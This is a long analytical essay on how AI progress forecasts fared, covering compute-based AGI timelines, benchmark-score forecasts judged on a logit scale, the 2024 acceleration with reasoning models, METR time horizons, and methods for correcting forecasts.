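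Davidson's best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap would take about seven years. With feedback and rising investment, Davidson expected it to take only about three, according to Alexander's 2023 review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander compares the path to the side of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden steps.

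Davidson's new model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson improved the model's structure but kept a similarly slow rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks feedback had barely begun to have any effect between 2020 and 2025, so it would not explain why Cotra's growth rate was too low in those years.

Alexander reports that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. The better growth rates alone move the model's central date from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from cutting the computation required for AGI from $10^{36}$ to about $10^{32}$ FLOP, on the grounds that AI systems of 2024 could already do a few percent of the tasks in AI research. That percentage is domain evidence and is hard to measure, so the 2030 date depends partly on a judgement about what those systems could do.

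### What the critics got right

Yudkowsky objects to the anchors because nobody knows whether the computation in a brain can be used to estimate the computation an AI needs. Alexander replies that the anchors hardly affected the forecast date. If he keeps only the one he finds most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, the date barely changes, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. He admits that this may have been luck.

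The arithmetic partly supports him. If the requirement is a hundred times too high, the date is about five years too late at 2.5-fold annual growth and two years too late at 10.7-fold. The error in the growth rate shifts the date by 18 years over the same twelve orders of magnitude. But the anchors range over 13 orders of magnitude, and an error that large in the requirement would matter as much as the growth rate did.

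Alexander also argues that we can now rule out the shortest effective horizons, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours. This is less convincing, because a system may be able to do tasks longer than those it got feedback on in training. In Karnofsky's example, a model that learns to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay could write a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays.

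Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that some new approach would make the whole calculation irrelevant. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane, and by 1920 people could, but it would be odd to call the difference a steady gain in efficiency. Alexander concludes that no such break had occurred by 2026. He counts two changes of trend. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra's data already included, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models. He doubts the second was large enough to explain much of Cotra's error.

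Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. AI could therefore arrive early either because existing methods improved faster than forecast or because new ones replaced them. Alexander credits him with being right about the direction of the forecast's error, although existing methods improved quickly and no new paradigm was necessary. But no one could have used the argument to decide whether to expect AGI in 2030 or 2045.

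Nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, argues that Cotra's model is mostly an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computation. If computation becomes cheap enough, even a very wasteful route to AI will be affordable. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model is still useful because it turns them into a date. He also expects AGI to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption won't matter much.

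But Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. Alexander considers this the better criticism. A complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two numbers, and Nostalgebraist had identified the one that turned out to matter most.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident. Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the computation required, but fixed values for core variables such as the time better algorithms would take to halve that requirement. Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to improve faster than she did. Alexander agrees with both points but notes that Hobbhahn had two more years of data. He thinks a formal analysis with distributions for these rates might have shown that they were crucial.

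### A wrong number or a change of regime?

Cotra's error looks more like a wrong growth rate than a sudden change in the pace of progress. Hernandez and Brown found a 1.7-fold yearly gain on one image task from 2012 to 2019, and the earlier paper led by Ho found a threefold yearly gain from 2012 to 2023. Those periods overlap heavily, so the difference probably comes mostly from what the researchers measured. When Cotra chose her growth rate, leading systems were probably already improving faster than that.

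There may also have been a regime shift, with progress speeding up after 2023. The sixfold and 60-fold estimates, which rely more on recent models, are consistent with this, but their ranges are too wide to be sure. The form of the forecasting model may also be flawed. If algorithms save more at larger scales, a single yearly multiplier for all levels of computation is only an approximation.

Hobbhahn's proposal would have made the original forecast less confident without anyone having to know the right rate. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had kept Cotra's other post-2025 growth rates but given a 50 percent chance to a 1.3-fold yearly gain from algorithms, 30 percent to 1.7-fold and 20 percent to threefold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude would then take about 30, 24 or 16 years. The median would still fall in the 2040s or around 2050, but the chance of AGI by about 2036 would be 20 percent,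 even before allowing for uncertainty about the requirement. Cotra, who included that uncertainty, gave about 15 percent by that date.

However, the forecaster would have needed a reason to include a threefold gain. The fastest rate Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate the crossing takes 22 years and ends in 2042, so a distribution fitted only to her historical figures would still have left out what happened. To include a faster rate, a forecaster had to suspect that frontier models were improving much faster than programs for an old image task. The people training those models were probably in the best position to notice this.

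## Benchmark scores: why saturation came years early

A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked within a few years, unlike Cotra's date for transformative AI, which nobody can check yet. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and developers compete to publish the best score. In three forecasting exercises since 2021, most forecasters greatly underestimated progress, and models approached saturation on some tests years earlier than forecast. In a fourth exercise, the forecasters were mostly right.

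### Three years of progress in one

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, describes a contest that his research group at Berkeley opened in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems that a model must answer without being given options, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

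When the forecasts were made, the best model solved 6.9 percent of MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and just over 50 percent by June 2025, and Steinhardt found even the later figure surprisingly high. The score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent, about what they had expected three years later. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was about 68 percent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. However, models improved less than forecast at recognising images that someone had altered to fool them.

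The timing of Minerva's release made the MATH miss look worse. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Minerva had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

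One reader of Steinhardt's results recalled that researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH before the contest, which was a reason to forecast a wide range of scores. The same reader suggested looking up how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year, a base rate that would have helped the forecasters.

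Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, just after Minerva. He listed specific improvements researchers might make, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated what each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the next MATH result, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The public forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2.

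### The Olympiad gold medal

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months and a financial or competitive reason to persuade each other, but neither group changed its views much on the long-run dangers that were the main subject. Participants also forecast scores on several AI benchmarks and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

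AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and the specialists 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
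| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event given a 2.3 percent chance will sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't make that forecast unreasonable, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to put down to chance. The Olympiad result alone has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favour of the specialists' view. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but the real figure must be well below that, because better language models contributed to all four and the outcomes were therefore not independent.

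The participants also had a warning in Steinhardt's results, which at least one of them cited as a reason not to underestimate progress. They submitted most of their forecasts between July and October 2022. Yet in the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55 percent, less than five points above what Minerva had just scored, though some of them may not have heard of Minerva's result.

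General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the miss, because the same people overestimated direct air capture. The median superforecaster expected it to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so the rule's success doesn't show that it would have predicted the AI scores.

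### FrontierMath and a very small coding test

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's newer project, which asks a standing panel of 339 experts for forecasts every month. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, and technical staff at AI companies. One of its first questions, in 2025, was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished math problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

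The survey reported a best score so far of 19 percent. The median expert expected 75 percent by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90 percent, which the panel defined as saturation.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most about the long run. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls forecasting scores of 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030. The actual score was already about 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026.

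The panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, reported that the best model originally scored zero on the hard problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent, perhaps because he used a different set of problems.

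This miss is weaker evidence than it seems because the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. A commenter added that earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was still reached five years early, because the question counts the best score achieved.

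### The S-curve and the logit scale

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve because a test usually has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. The same improvement in ability adds little to the score while models can solve only the easiest problems, a lot once they reach the medium ones, and little again when only the hardest remain.

The logit scale straightens this curve. For a score $p$, written as a fraction, the logit is

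$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50 percent has a logit of 0, and 73 percent has a logit of 1. A model that starts at 2 percent and gains one logit a year will score about 5, 13, 29, 53, 75, 89 and then 96 percent. A forecaster who looked only at the first two scores in percentage points would expect three more points a year. Todd says he made this scale error, which was described earlier. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is about the same amount of progress as going from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12.

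On FrontierMath, the best score was 2 percent in late 2024 and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Those scores are −3.89 and −0.38 in logits, a gain of 3.52 in about a year. At that rate the next eight and a half months add 2.49, which brings the logit to 2.11 in mid-September 2026. Converting back:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2.11}} \approx 0.89$$

The forecast of 89 percent is close to the 94 percent that Todd reports. Continuing the line in percentage points would have given 68.

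### Was it the same test?

FrontierMath has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder expansion, Tier 4. The panel's question covered Tiers 1–3, and Todd was scoring his answer to that question, so the tiers appear to match. But Epoch AI changed some of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that it released a new version on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of the whole benchmark. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five.

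Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on Tiers 1–3 with 87 percent. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is about 50 percent overall. The increase from 50 to 87 percent is due partly to a better model and partly to better answer keys.

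The early scores can be roughly corrected for errors in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* mentions an initial review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. If no model could get credit for those problems, the highest possible score on the old version was about 67 percent. The early scores of 2 and 40.7 percent would then be equivalent to 3 and 61 percent on a sound test, and the logit line through them reaches 96 percent in September 2026. If the share of flawed problems is instead 42 percent, the final figure, the line reaches 98 percent. The line's forecast is still fairly accurate, though it is now slightly high instead of slightly low.

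The errors also show how badly a forecaster can misjudge a benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI's earlier post, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems and allowed for 10 percent to be cautious. If the later audit is right, a forecaster who predicted in 2025 that models would be able to solve 94 percent of such problems could have judged the models' ability correctly and still got the score wrong.

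Todd's forecast was too low on either version of the test. He expected 32 percent at the end of 2026, but models had passed that score a year earlier on the uncorrected version.

### What a forecaster could have fitted in mid-2025

The calculation above uses a score from the end of 2025, which neither Todd nor the panel had in the summer. They had scores of 2 percent from late 2024 and 19 percent from half a year later. Continuing that gain of 2.4 logits in six months gives 73 percent at the end of 2025, far above the actual 40.7 percent.

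Even that line depends on the date assigned to the second score. By OpenAI's own measurement, its model o3 had raised the record from 2 to about 25 percent within a month of FrontierMath's release. When Epoch AI tested o3, the best result was 18.7 percent. A forecaster who dated this jump to December 2024 would have seen no progress for the next six months and might have drawn a flat line. Two data points could reasonably support any forecast from 19 to 73 percent for the end of the year.

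A better method was to apply the rate of improvement from an older test. Between August 2021 and June 2023, the best MATH score rose from 6.9 to 69.6 percent, or about 1.8 logits a year. Starting from 19 percent in mid-2025, that rate gives 37 percent at the end of 2025 and 78 percent at the end of 2026. The first forecast would have been nearly right and the second too low. Choosing MATH makes the method look better, since a good precedent is easy to pick in hindsight, but LAMBADA would have given an even faster rate.

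The expert panel's median was much lower, at 75 percent by the end of 2030. Reaching that from 19 percent in mid-2025 means gaining less than half a logit a year. A scale error does not explain this, because even a straight line in percentage points through the two known scores reaches 70 percent by the end of 2026. The experts expected the recent trend to slow sharply. Todd says he often put his own forecasts halfway between the older rate of AI progress and the faster one seen since 2024, because he could not tell which would last.

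Logit lines can also badly overestimate progress. Scores on MATH rose by 2.6 logits in the first year of Steinhardt's contest. At that pace the score would have been about 95 percent in June 2023, but it was 69.6 percent. (A version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3 percent soon afterwards, but the contest did not allow calculators.) One Epoch AI researcher expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50 percent at the end of 2025 and thought 75 percent was a reasonable forecast. The researcher later concluded that they had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

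### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing marking

The way a test awards credit can make scores rise more steeply. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models have but small ones lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small models. On some arithmetic tasks, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose quickly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps came from the choice of measure. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores on the same kind of arithmetic rose smoothly as models grew. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy was above zero.

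As in the twenty-step test described earlier, FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. If each problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability $r$, independently of the others, its expected score is $r^{10}$. Scores of 2, 40.7 and 94 percent then correspond to error rates per step of about 32, 9 and 0.6 percent. Nobody has counted the steps, so these rates are only illustrative.

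Even so, the figures suggest that all-or-nothing marking does not explain everything. If improvement had been steady, the error rate would have fallen by the same factor in equal periods. Here it fell nearly fourfold in 2025 and then fourteenfold in eight and a half months. The rough correction for faulty problems changes these factors to about six and eight, which is closer to steady but still shows some acceleration.

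Minerva poses a similar difficulty. If a MATH problem takes five steps, the rise from 6.9 to 50.3 percent means that the error rate per step fell from 41 to 13 percent. That change is smaller than the sevenfold rise in the score, but a single model still made nearly all of the gain. Partial credit would have revealed how close the earlier models were, but not that Google was about to train a large model on 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text.

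A forecaster also needs the smoother measure in advance. After a jump, forecasters can usually find one by trying different kinds of partial credit until the curve looks smooth. Models initially scored zero on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, and the logit of zero is undefined. On a set of 15 problems, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so it does not establish that a model has no ability.

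Steady progress on the separate steps of a task may matter little to someone who needs the whole task done. A program that fails its last test case doesn't work, and a proof with one false step is invalid. A jump in the whole-task score can therefore reflect a real jump in usefulness, but measuring the separate steps would have given better warning of it, which is a reason to track both.

### The survey that was mostly right

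AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast results on five benchmarks one year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Their median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems not scored in percentages, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. The table compares the other four forecasts with Hypermind's for MATH. "Shortfall" is how far the result exceeded the forecast, so a negative number means the forecast was too high.

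| Benchmark | Score beforehand | Forecast | Result | Shortfall in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.0 |
| MATH, Hypermind, 2021 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 |

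The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because low and high forecasts offset each other. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the final value among people who answered before o3's release and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards. But the respondents judged their own uncertainty well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87 percent of these ranges on SWE-bench Verified, 77 percent on FrontierMath and 70 percent on Cybench.

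The Cybench forecast was the clear miss, although progress on the benchmark was not unusual. Its score rose 2.1 logits during the year, the same as OSWorld's. Some respondents noted only that the tasks were hard and apparently did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. This domain evidence was plausible, but it made the forecast worse. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores usually rise fast on the steep part of the S-curve, and their forecasts were too high.

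The survey did well partly because its horizon was short, since an error of one logit a year becomes five logits by 2030. But that can't be the main reason. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MATH when predicting only about ten months ahead, and models beat Todd's sixteen-month forecast in under five months. Short forecasts have continued to fail since. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes one of the blogger's mid-January forecasts for the year, about the length of software tasks AI could complete, as clearly too conservative by early March.

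The starting score also doesn't explain which forecasts succeeded. The MATH forecast failed from a low starting score, but the FrontierMath forecast succeeded from an even lower one, partly because of o3. The Cybench forecast missed even though the starting score was 35 percent, which gave forecasters more evidence than a few lucky answers. That miss looks large in percentage points partly because the S-curve is steep in the middle, but it was also the survey's largest in logits.

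The choice of forecasters seems to matter more. AI Digest's respondents predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Some months later, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, predicted 32 percent for a date a year later than that. The panel had plenty of technical expertise, and Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists and people from industry or policy. AI Digest's respondents had probably followed model releases more closely, and they had volunteered for a survey about fast progress.

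It is less clear that the survey respondents were better forecasters in general. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. The respondents as a group may have looked accurate because they were inclined to expect rapid progress and the year happened to bring it. The five benchmarks were also not independent tests of their skill, because the same models set most of the records. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

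## The change of trend in 2024

In early 2025, forecasters could extrapolate AI progress from several years of data or from the few leading models released since about the middle of 2024, which gave a much faster rate. The accuracy of many benchmark forecasts made that year depended on which rate the forecaster trusted.

### What reasoning models changed

For several years, developers had improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them to predict the next word in more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

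OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try a task and then adjusting it to make successful behaviour more likely. A developer might give the model a maths problem with a known answer and collect 64 attempts. If eight are correct, training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in those eight. Nobody has to write a correct solution, but a program must be able to check the answer. This suits maths and code better than work like picking a research direction, where it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

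Reasoning models also use more computation while answering. Taking more steps lets a model try an approach, find a mistake and start again, so the same model can score higher when it is allowed more steps. Forecasts based on training computation, such as Cotra's, had no separate term for the computation used in answering.

The most visible jump came on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation.

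After barely moving for four years, the score rose from 5 to 75.7 percent in well under a year, a gain of 4.1 logits. The one intermediate step was o1-preview, which solved about a fifth of the puzzles in September. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Reasoning models at first solved only a few percent of its puzzles, but the leading systems had passed 80 percent by early 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

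### How long a task can AI complete?

ARC-AGI shows a jump on one kind of puzzle. The most widely used measure of the general trend is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their average successful time becomes the length of the task. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and a fitted curve relates success to length:

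$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50 percent, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour.

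The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system takes to do it. AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon applies to self-contained work that a new hire could do without knowing the project. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

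In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double.

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The top row includes the recent models, so the older ones must have been improving more slowly than it suggests. (For the earliest models, the right-hand column reuses estimates from the original tasks.)

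The enlarged task set soon became too easy to measure the leading models as well. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at work that depends on judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

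### The break in Epoch's index

Epoch AI measures progress in another way, by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is high for a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard. In logits, the score is $\alpha(C - D)$, so if a model family's ability rises steadily, its logit score rises in a straight line on every benchmark, as in the S-curve example earlier. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, because their scores show how much harder the second is, even for models tested on only one.

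On this index, Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In the same analysis, it found that METR's horizon began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. In another study, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best.

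The best-fitting date for the acceleration, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning models came out. The date is probably imprecise, because developers release only a few record-setting models in any half-year, and one strong model can move the best-fitting break by months. If it is right, something other than reasoning models must have started the acceleration. Epoch AI also compared models by type and found that since September 2024 the record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. This comparison is better evidence that reasoning training mattered, although developers had also shifted their effort toward reasoning models by then.

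### Why the break was hard to call

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 cannot tell whether the time horizon will double every seven months, as it had since 2019, or every four, as it seemed to be doing recently. If it doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. The two rates are about 1.71 and 3 doublings a year, and their midpoint is 2.36.

| Assumption | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
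|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Halfway | 5.1-fold | 26-fold |
| Doubling every four months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

The compromise limits the error to a factor of about 1.6 after a year, whichever rate continues. But it is almost certain to be wrong, and the error grows to a factor of 2.4 in the second year. Every forecast based on it will also be off in the same direction. Todd hedged this way and found that progress stayed on the faster trend and most of his early forecasts were too slow. He also says he gave too little weight to the chance of a further acceleration.

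Cotra made a similar compromise a year later. On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace continued, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The latest figures, at about a working week (40 hours), are well above her 24-hour forecast and well below her revised one, though the new tasks make the comparison rough.

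Noise in the measurements explains much of the difficulty in telling the two trends apart. A seven-month doubling time and a four-month one diverge by only about a tenth of a doubling each month. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or roughly one doubling either side of the estimate, and the two trends take about nine months to diverge by one doubling. For Opus 4.6 the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, and the same calculation gives about seventeen months. The uncertainty grew because few of the tasks were still too hard for the models. Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

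The growth rate is less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks and their horizon estimates therefore share many errors. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that mistakes in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis.

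Even so, the change looked modest at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then, so he saw 2025 as somewhat faster than the historical trend, but not much. Five months later, the enlarged task set gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

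### Correcting a forecast by its latest error

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades. Michael Clements and David Hendry studied failed economic forecasts in the 1990s and concluded that the usual cause was a shift in the level around which a quantity moves. A model fitted to the old data keeps predicting a return to the old level, so its errors are repeatedly in the same direction. One remedy, which they call intercept correction, is to add the latest error to the next forecast. If a model predicted inflation of 2 percent and actual inflation was 5 percent, the forecaster adds three points to the model's next prediction.

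Adding the latest error to the next forecast works well after a single shift in level, but less well when the growth rate changes. If the horizon goes from 1.7 doublings a year to 3, an uncorrected forecast is 1.3 doublings too low after one year, 2.6 after two and 3.9 after three. Correcting the forecast each year keeps the error at 1.3 doublings, because the forecaster starts from the right level but still expects the old rate. Clements and Hendry also studied forecasts that repeat the latest growth rate. In this example, those would be accurate from the second year on.

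METR's figures allow a rough test. On the enlarged task set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes nine months later. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only 146 minutes. The table shows what someone with these figures could have predicted for November 2026.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
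| Seven-month doubling from February 2025, uncorrected | 8 hours |
| Seven-month doubling, corrected by the latest error | 17 hours |
| Halfway between seven- and four-month doubling, from the latest figure | 27 hours |
| Four-month doubling, from the latest figure | 43 hours |
| Latest nine-month growth rate repeated | 50 hours |

The latest models have time horizons of about a working week, and the last two methods came closest to predicting this. But this test favours them, because the recent pace happened to continue. If the latest error is only noise, correcting for it carries that noise into the next forecast. When errors are independent from one period to the next, the correction doubles the variance of the forecast error. Repeating the latest growth rate is riskier still. Depending on where Opus 4.5's true horizon lay within its interval, that method would have predicted anything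 from 11 to 340 hours.

How much to correct a forecast therefore depends on whether the latest miss had a lasting cause. A new training method that several companies could copy was a good reason to expect a lasting cause, but forecasters could not have learned about it from the trend curve.

### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani drew the opposite conclusion from the same change. They argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, and its growth slowed after that. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

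As they acknowledge, that comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 20 percent error on a three-hour horizon is 36 minutes, while a 50 percent error on a four-minute horizon is only two minutes, so the last few models largely determine the fit. They also judged each curve on the data used to fit it, which tends to favour their curve because it had an extra parameter.

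The S-curve implied a low ceiling of a little over three hours. A curve of this form is at half its final height at its steepest point, and the best models of June 2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks. The interval for that estimate included three hours, but Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was much harder to reconcile with the curve.

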